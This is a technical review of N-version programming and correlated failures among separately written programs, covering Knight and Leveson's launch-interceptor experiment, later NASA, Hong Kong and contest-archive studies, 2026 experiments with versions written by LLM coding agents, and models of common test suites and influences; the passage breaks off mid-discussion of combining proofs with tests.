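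Littlewood and colleagues have least doubt about using several versions when the versions don't compete for the same money, as when a project has already made each one as reliable as it can or is combining existing products. Several versions also protect against the unusually bad program that development sometimes produces, because two separate teams are unlikely both to produce one. A developer might reasonably pay for this protection even if the average improvement were small.

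### Estimating the dependence in advance

A developer needs the variance or covariance of the difficulty functions to predict a new system's reliability with either model. Estimating θ at even one input requires many separately written programs, and a typical project has two or three. Littlewood and colleagues conclude that the variance can't be estimated for a new development, although it can be in experiments with many versions.

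Borrowing a figure from an earlier experiment doesn't solve the problem, because it isn't clear which figure to borrow. In Knight and Leveson's data, the average cross-university pair failed 30 times as often as it would if failures were independent, and 64 times less often than a single version. Popov and colleagues ask what would happen if both universities' programs became 100 times as reliable. The pair would fail about once in a billion inputs if the factor of 30 stayed the same, but about once in 10 million if the factor of 64 did. There is no theory for determining which factor, if either, should carry over.

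An assessor can sometimes show that a claimed failure probability is too low by testing the two versions separately on different classes of input. In the running example, suppose the testers identify the hard 1% of inputs as a class and find that each version fails on a tenth of it. Multiplying the two versions' failure rates within each class and then averaging over the classes gives a joint failure probability of 1 in 10,000. Littlewood and colleagues propose this figure as a limit on what a developer may claim. They expect failures to be positively correlated within each class too, so the true probability is probably no lower. An assessor could therefore use the figure to reject a claim of 1 in a million, but not to establish that the system achieves 1 in 10,000. The method works only if the testers' classes separate the hard inputs from the easy ones.

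Language models have weakened the objection that nobody can obtain enough programs. Almeida and colleagues collected up to 2,000 programs from each of 14 models for each problem, which let them estimate the difficulty of every test input directly. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) similarly covers twelve models and 224 problems. A developer planning to use AI-written versions could sample the same models on the real specification and estimate the variance before choosing versions.

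But the contest problems were small, with known correct answers and at most 5,000 test inputs each. A sample of that size provides little evidence about inputs that occur once in a million uses, however many programs the developer generates. Estimating θ also requires an oracle, and if the oracle were based on the same misunderstanding as the programs, the measured dependence would be too low.

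## Do separately written programs fail on the same inputs?

Eckhardt and Lee proved that separately written programs should fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, but their proof doesn't give the size of the effect. If difficulty hardly varied between inputs, multiplying failure rates would introduce little error. Measuring the effect requires having many people write the same program and counting how often their versions fail together. Knight and Leveson did this in the mid-1980s, in the first experiment designed to test independence statistically.

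### The launch interceptor experiment

Knight and Leveson took their problem from an aerospace company. The program, part of a simple anti-missile system, receives up to 100 points from a radar and checks fifteen conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius. It combines the answers to determine whether to launch an interceptor. Each run produces 241 yes-or-no results, and Knight and Leveson counted a run as a failure if any result was wrong or the program crashed.

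Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a version in Pascal. Knight and Leveson had rewritten the specification to remove ambiguities found in an earlier experiment elsewhere. They told the students not to discuss the work with each other and answered questions by email. Each student received fifteen worked examples for debugging, and each finished program then had to pass 200 randomly generated tests. Each program got a different set, because using the same tests would have removed the same faults from all of them.

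Knight and Leveson ran the 27 accepted versions on a million random inputs and checked their answers against those of a 28th program, the "gold" version, which had already passed several million tests in the earlier experiment. This comparison couldn't detect a mistake common to all 28 programs, but Knight and Leveson point out that such a mistake could only have strengthened their conclusion. Each input represents an unusual radar event, so they estimate that the million inputs correspond to about twenty years of use.

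Of the 27 versions, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs, including six that never failed. The average version failed on about 700 of the million inputs. The worst failed 9,656 times, more than all the others combined.

Knight and Leveson used each version's own failure rate, pᵢ, to calculate how often two or more versions would fail on the same input if their failures were independent. Under independence, the probability that no version fails on a given input is the product of all the (1 − pᵢ). The probability that only version i fails is pᵢ times the product of (1 − pⱼ) for all the other versions, and summing this over all versions gives the probability that exactly one fails. Subtracting both probabilities from 1 gives the probability that two or more fail.

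If the versions failed independently, at the failure rates seen in the experiment, two or more would fail together on about 126 of the million inputs. They did so on 1,255. The difference is about 100 standard deviations (z = 100.51), and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

The same failure rates also give the expected number of larger coincidences, where the departure from independence is far greater:

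| Versions failing on the same input | Inputs expected if independent | Inputs observed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 126 | 551 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 343 |
| 4 or more | less than 0.01 | 361 |

Three or more of the 27 versions failed together on 704 of one million inputs. If the versions had failed independently, this should have happened about once in two million inputs. On two inputs, eight versions failed. Large coincidences matter because engineers add versions to a vote to survive them, and three simultaneous failures defeat a vote among five versions.

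Voting still helped a great deal. In their later reply to critics, Knight and Leveson give an average failure rate of 0.0007 for one version and 0.00004 for three versions taking a vote, which is nearly twenty times lower. But an engineer who assumed that the versions failed independently would have predicted that the vote would fail on about 1 input in a million, instead of 40.

### How different people come to fail together

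Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the 27 programs, and about half of them involved two or more programs. They describe two of the shared faults in detail.

Programs can share a fault and still rarely fail together because of it. Several launch conditions require the program to compare angles. Four of the programmers compared their cosines instead, which gives the same answer in exact arithmetic. But the programs compared numbers only to a limited precision, and near 0 or 180 degrees a cosine hardly changes with the angle, so the programs could treat the cosines of different angles as equal. This mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each affected version, but it made two versions fail on the same input only eight times.

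The other mistake was in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can do this by measuring the angle at one point between the other two. The points are in line if the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot one of the two cases. This mistake made one version fail 231 times and another 37 times. The counts differed because the rest of their algorithms differed, but the first version also failed on all 37 inputs where the second did.

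Knight and Leveson attribute the two mistakes to a poor grasp of numerical analysis and of geometry, not to the specification. In a questionnaire, the students gave strikingly similar answers about which parts of the problem had caused them the most trouble.

Every shared fault that Knight and Leveson examined involved versions from both universities. If a shared classroom were the cause, the coincident failures should have clustered within each university. One Virginia version failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine version failed on all of them. Given the two versions' failure rates, chance would have produced less than one shared failure.

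Programs can also fail on the same inputs without sharing a fault. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) traced the failures to the code in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*. Some programmers had made equivalent errors, but in other cases apparently unrelated errors, sometimes in different parts of the programs, made the programs fail together. Knight and Leveson say this puzzled them until they looked at what the programs had to compute for those inputs as well as at the faulty lines.

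Suppose a radar reports three points almost in a straight line. Such points make it hard to correctly program both the measurement of the angle between them and the calculation of the circle through them. One programmer may get the angle wrong and another the circle, and both programs then fail on these inputs. The difficulty function is high for these inputs even though the programmers made different mistakes. Brilliant and colleagues conclude that minor changes in how the programmers worked would have done little to prevent such failures.

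### Objections to the experiment

Avizienis and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, argued that Knight and Leveson had not really tested N-version programming. In their view, a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before the versions were accepted.

Critics of Knight and Leveson's experiment complained that the programmers were students. Knight and Leveson agree that this is a limitation, but the UCLA experiments used students too. They also doubt that professionals' programs would have failed together less often, since beginners' errors may well be more random. An Irvine participant with more than ten years of professional experience wrote a program whose failures correlated with those of a program by a Virginia student who had none.

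The critics also complained that the experiment had no required development method or strict rules for communication. Knight and Leveson answer that they followed the UCLA group's own published definition of the technique and isolated the programmers in the same way, some of whom were 3,000 miles apart. They argue that UCLA's six-language study gave its programmers less room to differ, because its 64-page specification prescribed algorithms and intermediate results. Their own specification was a tenth as long and described only what to compute.

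Joseph objected that 200 acceptance tests were far too few for critical software. Knight and Leveson replied that the students had already tested their own programs, and that the 200 tests were only an entry requirement for the experiment. The objection has some merit, because a version that fails on 1 input in 1,000 has an 82% chance of passing 200 tests. But more testing would help only if it removed the faults that cause coincident failures. Knight and Leveson cite an experiment with eight versions, by Timothy Shimeall and Leveson, in which extensive testing was unlikely to find those faults. They suggest that people who write tests tend to overlook the same things as people who write programs.

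Finally, Joseph disputed the definition of failure. He argued that a vote gives a wrong result only when a majority of versions produce *similar* wrong outputs, whereas Knight and Leveson counted any input on which a majority failed. They reply that a system has also failed if it produces no output when it should. That is right for a system that has to keep running, but less so for one that can stop safely when its versions disagree. When they repeated the vote separately for each of the 241 results, the outcome was identical, so the dispute does not affect their numbers.

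Knight and Leveson had the stronger argument in this exchange, because their critics had published no failure rates that contradicted theirs. But Knight and Leveson had no data on a stricter process, and nobody had given the same problem to two groups of programmers working under different rules.

### Stricter processes at NASA and in Hong Kong

NASA came closer to such a test. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* describes how sixty programmers from four universities developed and certified twenty versions of an aerospace program. The program estimates an aircraft's acceleration from eight sensors and must keep working when some fail. Knight and Leveson say that the development method was closely related to that of the six-language study, and that Kelly, one of their critics, was in the group that analysed the results.

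The versions went through 1,196 certification tests, about six times as many as Knight and Leveson had used, before running on 920,746 further inputs. They still did not fail independently, and as many as eight failed on the same input. The average version failed on 6 inputs in 1,000, and the average three-version vote failed on 2 in 10,000, a thirtyfold improvement.

In *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, Cai, Lyu and Vouk (2005) report a single-version failure rate of 0.069 for the NASA programs, more than ten times Knight and Leveson's rate. That figure is hard to reconcile with the nearly 100,000 failures they also report. Dividing those failures by twenty versions and 920,746 inputs gives a rate of about 0.005, which is close to Knight and Leveson's.

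In 2002, Cai and colleagues had 34 teams of four undergraduates at the Chinese University of Hong Kong write the same program again. The specification no longer contained most of the errors that had troubled the NASA teams. After about 1,200 acceptance tests, the versions ran on 100,000 random inputs. Thirty of the 34 never failed. The other four produced 57 coincident failures, none involving more than two versions.

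Cai and colleagues don't compare this total with independence, but their failure counts make the comparison possible. Chance alone would have produced about 63 coincident failures, slightly more than the 57 observed:

| Pair of versions | Coincident failures if independent | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| 22 and 34 | 8 | 25 |
| 29 and 34 | 37 | 32 |
| 22 and 29 | 17 | 0 |

This result is the best evidence the critics have. Cai and colleagues attribute it to the stable specification, a cleaner procedure and better-trained students. But the total depends on three pairs of programs, one of which failed together three times as often as expected by chance. With so few faulty versions, one more shared fault could have reversed the result.

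Their estimate of the benefit is also too high. They calculate that three versions were 900 to 20,000 times as reliable as one, but they counted each coincident failure against only one set of three versions. Two versions that fail together will outvote any third version, and there were 32 other versions, so each failing pair belongs to 32 sets. Counting all 32 reduces the improvement to a factor of about 460, which is still the largest in any of these experiments.

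Before the acceptance tests, the Hong Kong teams had made many shared mistakes, including some that NASA's programmers had made 17 years earlier. For example, eleven NASA teams and four Hong Kong teams failed to make the program cut each sensor reading to 12 bits. In both projects, shared faults were most frequent in the module that displays results, which was among the easiest to write. Cai and colleagues suspect that programmers gave it little attention because it was easy. If they are right, an input can be "difficult" in Eckhardt and Lee's sense because programmers considered the code that handles it too simple to check.

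The acceptance tests exposed these mistakes, so testing can remove shared faults when someone has thought to include the inputs that trigger them. The Hong Kong findings are therefore a little more hopeful than Knight and Leveson's reply to Joseph.

### A contest archive with thousands of programs

In an experiment with only a few dozen versions, one bad program or one shared mistake can dominate the results. Van der Meulen (2008), in *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity*, avoided this problem by using the archive of an online programming contest, which held more than 2.5 million submissions to about 1,500 problems. About half of the contestants were in Asia and a quarter in Europe, so they had not all taken the same few courses.

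One problem that van der Meulen studied closely involves sequences of whole numbers. Each even number is halved to give the next number, and each odd number is multiplied by three and increased by one, until the sequence reaches 1. The sequence starting from 22, for example, has 16 numbers. Given two numbers, the program has to find the length of the longest sequence for any starting point between them. Van der Meulen collected 36,123 submissions from 13,575 people and ran them on every pair of numbers from 1 to 50, or 2,500 inputs.

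Even for such a small task, the submissions produced 1,991 different patterns of output, but only a few were common. In a third of the classified first attempts, the programmer had assumed that the second number would never be smaller than the first, although this isn't in the specification. Programs with this mistake all fail on the same inputs, which make up nearly half of the total.

Van der Meulen then removed the worst programs from the pool step by step. At each stage he calculated how much less often two randomly chosen programs both fail than one program fails alone. When the programs were poor, the reduction was close to what independent failures would give, but that reduction is small for poor programs. If each program fails on a tenth of inputs, adding a second independent program reduces failures only tenfold.

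The benefit of adding a second program grew as the programs improved, until the average program failed on fewer than about 1 input in 200. Beyond that point, a pair was roughly 100 times as reliable as a single program, and further improvement in the pool made little difference. If programs that each fail on 1 input in 10,000 failed independently, a pair would be 10,000 times as reliable as one, so assuming independence would overstate the benefit by a factor of about 100. Across sixty other problems, with 89,402 programs in all, the average benefit for reliable programs was again around a hundredfold.

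The assumption of independence therefore does more harm the more reliable the programs are, and critical tasks require reliable programs. Van der Meulen attributes this to increasing correlation between the faults that remain as programs become more reliable.

Writing the two programs in different languages, chosen from C, C++ and Pascal, brought only a small gain overall. Pascal programmers made almost no mistakes with the language's standard counting loop, while C and C++ programmers often stopped one step too early or started one too late. Pairing a Pascal program with one in C or C++ therefore gives some protection against loop errors, but a programmer can misread the order of two numbers in any language.

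These programs are tiny, and van der Meulen knew little about the people who wrote them. Two programs that never both failed on any of the 2,500 inputs may still share rarer faults. His hundredfold figure is an average for small contest problems, and a developer shouldn't expect it to carry over to software for a reactor or an aircraft.

### Coding agents repeat the experiment

In June 2026, Ron and colleagues gave Knight and Leveson's original specification to AI coding agents, which are language models with tools for writing and running code. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three languages (Pascal, Python and Rust) into 69 configurations and asked each to write one version. As in 1986, each agent received fifteen worked examples, and each version had to pass 200 random tests. Forty-eight versions passed, twelve were missing or incomplete, five crashed immediately and four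 gave wrong answers.

On a million random inputs, 27 of the 48 versions never failed. The average version failed on 387 inputs, compared with about 700 for the students' programs. Shape of Code cautions against concluding that agents write more reliable programs than people, since later experiments with human programmers also had much lower error rates than Knight and Leveson's.

Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected if they failed independently. One very poor version makes this excess look smaller than the tenfold excess of 1986. It failed on 10,469 inputs, so some of its failures would coincide with those of other versions by chance. Without it, only about 31 coincident failures would be expected, and almost all of the 429 would remain.

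Most of these failures came from one geometric mistake. Two of the launch conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. A program should find the smallest circle that contains all three points, but many versions found the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger. For example, a circle of radius 5 contains the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), but the circle through them has a radius of 13. If the permitted radius is 6, these programs wrongly report that the points do not fit.

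The mistake appeared in all three languages and in the work of several agents. In 81 pairs of versions written in different languages, the two versions failed on exactly the same inputs. Only the versions written by OpenAI's Codex agent had no failures.

A rarer fault resembles the students' trouble with cosines. Versions from one Gemini model compared the complementary angle (360 degrees minus the angle) with a threshold, while the reference program compared the angle itself. The two methods are equivalent in exact arithmetic but can disagree in borderline cases under the limited-precision comparison that the specification requires. Ron and colleagues attribute this fault to an ambiguity in the specification. The circle mistake differs in that nothing in the condition suggests the wrong circle.

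### How much of the agents' gain came from one bad version

Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 sets of three versions and took a majority vote in each. The mean number of failures fell from 387 for a single version to 131 for a set of three, and 68% of the sets never failed, compared with 56% of single versions. They regard this as the best support so far for having coding agents write several versions of a program.

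However, a mean is sensitive to extremes, and the worst version accounts for more than half of all the failures in the experiment. Any two other versions will outvote it on the roughly 10,000 inputs where only it fails. To estimate how much of the improvement this explains, one can work back from the published totals. They fit a pattern in which eighteen of the 48 versions, including the worst, failed on the same 419 inputs. A set of three fails on those inputs if it includes at least two of the eighteen. There are 5,406 such sets, which is all but 46 of the sets that failed, and their failures reproduce the mean of 131.

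The calculation can then be repeated without the worst version:

| Versions included | Mean failures, one version | Mean failures, three versions voting | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 48 | 387 | 131 | 3.0 times |
| All except the worst | 173 | 123 | 1.4 times |

About four fifths of the reduction therefore came from outvoting a single poor program. That is a real benefit, but more acceptance testing would have achieved it at lower cost. The worst version had only about a 12% chance of passing its 200 acceptance tests, and would almost certainly have failed a set of 1,000. A version with the circle mistake, however, would pass 1,000 tests about two times in three.

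Voting in threes did little against the shared mistake. A randomly chosen version has a 37.5% chance of failing on the 419 inputs, and a majority vote among three randomly chosen versions has a 31% chance. Larger votes would work better, because fewer than half of the versions are wrong on any input. A vote among all 48 would have made no errors in the million inputs, but it would have been wrong on all 419 if more than half of the versions had made the circle mistake.

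Knight and Leveson's result owes something to bad versions too, as Littlewood, Popov and Strigini found when they removed the four worst programs.

The four experiments that report or allow a calculation for three versions give very different results. All the rates below are failures per million inputs:

| Experiment | One version | Three versions voting | Three versions if independent | Improvement from voting |
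|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson, 27 versions | 700 | 40 | 1 | nearly 20 times |
| NASA, 20 versions | 6,000 | 200 | about 100 at most | 30 times |
| Hong Kong, 34 versions | 1,390 | 3 | 3 | 460 times |
| Coding agents, 48 versions | 387 | 131 | 0.3 | 3 times |

The agents wrote the most reliable programs on average and gained the least from voting. The rows aren't strictly comparable because the programs and inputs differ, but average reliability would not have predicted the gain from voting.

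### Many models and many problems

Ron and colleagues used a single problem, the launch interceptor, and generated only one version per configuration. In a much larger study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (July 2026), Nogueira and colleagues had twelve models solve 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, with three prompt styles and five attempts at each combination. They discarded the roughly 41% of programs that failed any of three basic tests and ran the rest on about thirty more tests per problem.

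For each pair of programs, they compared the number of tests that both failed with the number expected if each program's failures were spread randomly across the tests. On ordinary inputs, about 66% of pairs failed together significantly more often than expected. On edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, 72% did. Eckhardt and Lee's model suggests that dependence should be strongest on edge cases, since these are hard for nearly every program.

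They then measured what this dependence costs. Suppose that one program solves 88% of problems completely, and that a vote among three would solve 93% if their failures were independent. If the vote actually solves 90%, it has achieved two of the five available percentage points, or 0.4 of the possible gain. Nogueira and colleagues call this fraction redundancy effectiveness:

| How the versions were chosen | Three versions | Five versions |
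|---|---|---|
| All combinations | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| All from one model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| From at least two models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| All in one language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| In at least two languages | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| All from one style of prompt | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| From at least two styles of prompt | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Voting improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently, and by only about a quarter as much when one model wrote all the versions. Average reliability rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for three and 0.91 for five. Changing the model helped most, changing the language helped somewhat, and changing the prompt hardly helped, even when it asked for an unconventional solution. A team that asks one model for the same program five times in different words therefore gets much less protection than five independent versions would give.

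All twelve models had higher redundancy effectiveness when their programs were combined with other models' programs than with more of their own. Votes among versions from a single model still had a higher average reliability than mixed votes, at 0.92 compared with 0.90 for three versions, because the stronger models had more programs left after the basic tests and so contributed more of the single-model sets.

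The results also depend on which models are paired. The best pair, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, reached 0.59 with three versions and 0.69 with five. For one pair of weak models, a vote among five versions was less reliable than a single program. Stronger models tended to fail on different inputs from other models, although versions from the same strong model still failed together. Nogueira and colleagues left out the largest frontier models, partly because of cost, so the fractions could differ for the best models now available.

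They also read about 650 of the partly correct programs to find out why they failed. In one problem, which involved tracing connected values on a grid, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns. Most of these patterns came from the same error of relying on overall quantities, such as the size of the grid, and ignoring how the values were arranged. Brilliant and colleagues had found that different faults could cause failures on the same inputs. Here, similar faults caused failures on different inputs, which is better for voting because other versions may be right when one is wrong. But someone who saw only the test results might conclude that the programs had failed for 16 separate reasons, and overestimate how much they would vary on new inputs.

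None of the combinations did better than the best model alone. The most reliable pair, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-OSS, reached 0.97, while GPT-OSS alone reached 0.98. Ron and colleagues' experiment supports this result, since the Codex versions had no failures for a vote to correct. A developer who knows which model is best for a task may do better using it alone, but identifying that model requires tests that expose the mistakes the models share.

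## What a shared team adds: common tests, clarifications and reference programs

The programmers in these experiments mostly worked apart, and Knight and Leveson drew a different set of acceptance tests for each program. Eckhardt and Lee's proof also assumes this separation. In their model, versions fail together because some inputs are harder than others, but on any one input their failures are independent. A single team that writes several versions will usually test them all with one suite, settle each question about the specification once, and check the results against one reference program. Each of these practices can make the versions fail together even more often.

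### One test suite or two

Debugging changes the inputs on which a version fails. Popov and Littlewood (2004) added debugging to Eckhardt and Lee's model in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*. They treat a test suite as a random draw from all the suites a given procedure might produce, just as Eckhardt and Lee treat a version as a random draw from all the programs people might write. They also assume that the oracle recognises every failure and that programmers fix every fault it reveals without adding new ones.

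After debugging with test suite t, a randomly chosen version still fails on input x with probability ξ(x, t). This probability varies from suite to suite because only some suites expose the faults that cause failures on x. Its average over all suites, ζ(x), is the difficulty of x after testing.

If each version has its own suite, the two versions and the two suites are all separate draws, so:

P(both fail on x) = ζ(x)²

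The versions therefore still fail independently on each input, as they did before testing. If both versions go through the same suite t, they both fail with probability ξ(x, t)². Averaging this over the suites gives the mean of a square, which is the square of the mean plus the variance:

P(both fail on x) = ζ(x)² + Var(ξ(x, T))

Here T is the randomly drawn suite. The variance is zero only if every suite is equally effective against failures on x, which Popov and Littlewood consider unrealistic.

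Suppose that half of all test suites remove the fault that causes a failure on x, and the other half leave each version with a 0.2 chance of failing on x. A single version then fails on x with probability 0.1, whether or not it shares a suite with another version. If two versions are tested with separate suites, both fail with probability 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01. If they share a suite, half the time neither can fail, and half the time both fail with probability 0.2 × 0.2, so the overall probability that both fail is 0.02. Measuring the versions one at a time would not reveal this difference.

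This dependence adds to the effect of varying difficulty. If x belongs to a class that makes up 1% of inputs, and the other inputs cause no failures, each version fails on 1 input in 1,000. If the versions were fully independent, both would fail on 1 input in a million. Varying difficulty raises this to 100 in a million, and the common test suite raises it to 200 in a million.

A common suite can still be the better purchase. A team that has paid for two suites could run both of them on both versions, which Popov and Littlewood recommend considering when tests are expensive to write and cheap to run. The table applies this to the example, assuming that two suites which each miss the fault also miss it in combination:

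| Testing policy | One version fails on x | Both versions fail on x |
|---|---|---|
| A separate suite for each version | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| One common suite | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Both suites on both versions | 0.05 | 0.01 |

Running both suites on both versions can never make the pair less reliable than running one suite on each, because a failure that survives both suites would have survived either one. In the example, the pair is no more reliable than with separate suites, although each version is twice as reliable. The pair would also become more reliable if a suite could catch the fault in one version and miss the fault in the other. Separate suites are the better choice when tests take few resources to write and many to run. When both take many resources, the model does not determine which choice is better in general.

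Running more tests of the same kind also brings diminishing returns. *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) proves that applying one fault-finding method twice misses at least as many faults, on average, as two independent attempts would. Suppose a method has a 10% chance of missing each fault in one half of all faults and a 90% chance of missing each fault in the other half, so it misses 50% on average. Two independent attempts would miss 25%, but applying this method twice misses 41%, because the faults that survive the first attempt are mostly those the method is bad at finding. Combining it with a method that has the opposite strengths would miss only 9%. Few real methods will complement each other so neatly, but this is why a team should vary its methods before it extends its test suite.

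### When agreement decides what is correct

Back-to-back testing runs the versions on the same inputs, so it creates the same dependence as a common suite. It also has no separate oracle, so testers notice a failure only when the outputs differ. Popov and Littlewood can't calculate its effect in general, but they work out the two extremes. The method is as good as testing with a perfect oracle if versions that fail together always give different wrong outputs, because every failure then shows up. If they always give the same wrong output, testers miss every joint failure, and those are the failures that matter most.

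Suppose two versions each fail on 1,000 inputs in a million, including 100 on which they give the same wrong answer. The team investigates every disagreement and repairs the faults, so each version now fails on only those 100 inputs, a tenfold improvement. But a system that fails only when both versions fail still fails on the same 100 inputs as before, because the repairs removed only failures that the other version would have covered. Both versions now fail on exactly the same inputs, so the second adds no protection.

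When the output is yes or no, such as whether to shut down a reactor, the worst case is unavoidable because two wrong answers are always the same. With numerical outputs, unrelated mistakes will usually give different numbers, but a shared misreading of the specification can give the same number every time.

A third version can expose such a mistake if its developers read the specification differently. This happened with two faults in the PODS reactor project. Bishop reports that every fault found in the project's back-to-back tests came from an omission or ambiguity in the requirements, and that most affected only one version because the teams interpreted the gaps differently. A single team would be more likely to fill a gap the same way each time.

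Some early experiments used agreement between versions as their only standard of correctness. Knight and Leveson describe two, one by Ramamoorthy and colleagues and one by Dahll and Lahti, in which the researchers compared the outputs of two versions and accepted them whenever they matched, without checking them separately. This method cannot detect shared faults that produce identical outputs, so a low count of shared faults in such an experiment is weak evidence that there were few.

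### Influences that reach every version

Things other than a test suite can also affect every version in a project. Salako and Strigini (2013), in *When does ‘Diversity’ in Development Reduce Common Failures?*, extend the model to what they call common influences. A common influence is any circumstance that affects the development of both versions and could have turned out differently, such as a delivery deadline, a choice of compiler or a clarification of the specification.

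Let E be the influence, and let θA(x, E) and θB(x, E) be the probabilities that versions A and B fail on input x once E has taken a particular value. The versions fail independently on x for any fixed value of E. Averaging over the values that E might have taken gives:

P(both fail on x) = θA(x) × θB(x) + Cov(θA(x, E), θB(x, E))

The variance in Popov and Littlewood's result is the special case where the influence is the test suite and both versions come from the same development process.

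The covariance is positive if the circumstances that make x harder for one version also make it harder for the other. For example, a shortened deadline would give both teams less time to get x right. If version A then fails on x, an assessor should suspect that something went wrong in this project and trust version B less on x.

Programmers who learned from the same textbooks may all find the same inputs hard. This raises the difficulty function for those inputs but does not make one programmer's mistake depend on another's, so Salako and Strigini regard shared education as compatible with Eckhardt and Lee's assumption of separate development. A team's common influences add to whatever dependence between the programs' failures the programmers' shared background has already caused.

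Clarifications are harder to judge than deadlines because they also correct mistakes. Suppose two teams each have a 30% chance of misreading an ambiguous sentence, independently of each other, so both misread it 9% of the time. The project manager then sends both teams the same clarification, which is wrong 10% of the time, and both follow it. This cuts each version's chance of being wrong from 30% to 10%, but raises the chance that both are wrong from 9% to 10%.

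The result would be different for a majority vote among three versions. The clarification would reduce the chance of a wrong majority from 21.6% to 10%. A manager deciding whether to send a clarification therefore has to consider how the system combines its versions, as well as how likely the clarification is to be right.

Two people could instead answer the teams separately. If each answer were wrong 10% of the time, independently of the other, both versions would be wrong only 1% of the time. Salako and Strigini call this kind of change decoupling. They prove that decoupling never makes a pair less reliable on average if both versions come from the same kind of process and nothing else changes. If the processes differ, this still holds as long as the covariance is never negative.

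The condition that nothing else changes is important. A team could remove the influence of a common test suite by not testing at all, but the versions would then keep faults the tests would have found. Teams given separate answers to the same question could also end up building programs to different requirements, a risk the example leaves out.

Clarifications can be frequent. Bishop reports that teams in NASA's twenty-version experiment asked an average of 150 questions each, or about 3,000 in all, compared with 11 each in a later flight-control experiment. He recommends starting with a good specification, partly because many questions can overload the person answering them. Fewer questions also mean fewer chances for one wrong answer to reach every version. Popov and Littlewood suggest modelling a wrong instruction as a test suite in reverse, one that makes every version fail on the inputs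 it covers.

Some common influences reduce coincident failures. A manager might let two teams choose their own algorithms as long as they choose different ones. This makes each team's choice depend on the other's, but it may also make their mistakes less alike. A single team could follow the same rule easily, because it knows how it wrote the first version. Salako (2012), in *Extensions to Models of Coincident Failure in Multiversion Software*, also describes the arguments for and against letting teams talk. Teams that talk can correct each other's misunderstandings and combine their ideas, but they may also come to see the problem in the same way and acquire the same blind spots. Salako and Strigini have no general rule for deciding whether teams should talk, because the answer depends on how many errors the conversation removes and how many it spreads.

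When one team writes every version, the team is a common influence on them. Suppose half of all teams would understand a certain requirement, and the other half would write versions that each have a 0.2 chance of failing on it. Two versions from different teams both fail with probability 0.01, and two from the same team with probability 0.02, as with the test suites. The 0.02 figure is optimistic because it assumes that the versions fail independently once the team is known. A programmer who has just written one version may reuse its structure and its mistakes in the next.

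### Whose reading of the specification counts

Mistakes in the specification are more likely than mistakes in the code to survive testing. Bishop describes an experiment at the nuclear research centre in Karlsruhe, Germany, in which three teams wrote a reactor shutdown program from one specification. Of the 104 faults found, 12 came from the specification. After acceptance testing, 10 of those 12 remained, compared with 8 of the other 92. Programs that follow a faulty specification will pass tests that take their expected answers from it.

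Writing several specifications does little to solve this if they have the same author. Knight and Leveson discuss an experiment by Kelly and Avizienis that used three specifications, each in a different language. One person wrote all three, so Knight and Leveson judge that their "independence was syntactic only". Using a different notation can expose an omission by forcing the author to be more precise, but it can't correct a mistaken belief about the requirements that the author holds while writing all three.

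Ramamoorthy and colleagues took more care over this step. They obtained two independent specifications in a formal language and checked their consistency mathematically before anyone wrote the programs, which let them find and repair faults. But theirs was also one of the two experiments that accepted any output on which the programs agreed, so this check did not protect against mistakes that the programmers introduced later.

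A reference program makes one reading of the specification the standard for every version. Suppose a team writes a reference program and ten versions, and the reference and seven versions share a misunderstanding that gives the wrong answer on 1% of inputs. The other three versions are correct. When tested against the reference, the seven will appear perfect, and the three correct versions will appear to fail together on 1% of inputs. A majority vote among all ten will also appear perfect, although it is wrong on all of those inputs. Mistakes in a machine-learning benchmark's answer key can mislead in the same way.

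The size of the problem depends partly on where the reference program came from. Knight and Leveson's "gold" program was first written in Fortran for an earlier experiment at the Research Triangle Institute. They had it translated into Pascal, and people at the University of Virginia reviewed the translation in detail. The students who wrote the 27 versions had no part in it.

In Knight and Leveson's experiment, no more than eight of the 27 versions failed on the same input, so on every input at least nineteen gave the same 241 results as the gold program. If the gold program was wrong on any of the million inputs, at least nineteen students' programs were wrong in the same way. Knight and Leveson noted that a hidden shared mistake would only strengthen their conclusion, but it would weaken a developer's claim that the programs are safe.

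For the 2026 repeat with coding agents, Ron and colleagues wrote their own reference program in Python and validated it with 82 unit tests. The program uses the interior angle in the two launch conditions where the specification is ambiguous, so versions that used the complementary angle counted as wrong in borderline cases.

If the reference program had used the complementary angle, those versions would have passed, and versions that used the interior angle would have failed in the same cases. More unit tests could not have settled which reading was right, because someone has to choose a reading before writing the expected answer. The choice made little difference to the main result, since most of the coincident failures came from the mistake about circles, which is wrong on either reading, but it could determine which versions looked reliable in a program whose faults mostly involved ambiguous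 requirements.

### Two kinds of evidence with one assumption

A developer can try to avoid these problems by adding a different kind of evidence, such as a mathematical proof that the program meets its specification. As with any safety argument that combines two kinds of evidence, the benefit depends on how often the assumptions behind each fail together.

Bloomfield and Littlewood calculate the benefit for a proof combined with a set of tests. Suppose the tests support 81% confidence, as in the earlier example. The proof also has a 10% chance of resting on a false assumption but leaves no other doubt, so it supports 90% alone. With both, the claim can be false only if the proof's assumptions are false. The tests then leave their usual 10% doubt if their own assumptions hold, and give no protection if they don't:

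Doubt ≤ 0.1 × P(only the proof's assumptions are false) + P(both sets are false)

They calculate a confidence of 98.1% when the assumptions are independent. Their formula also gives the confidence when they are not:

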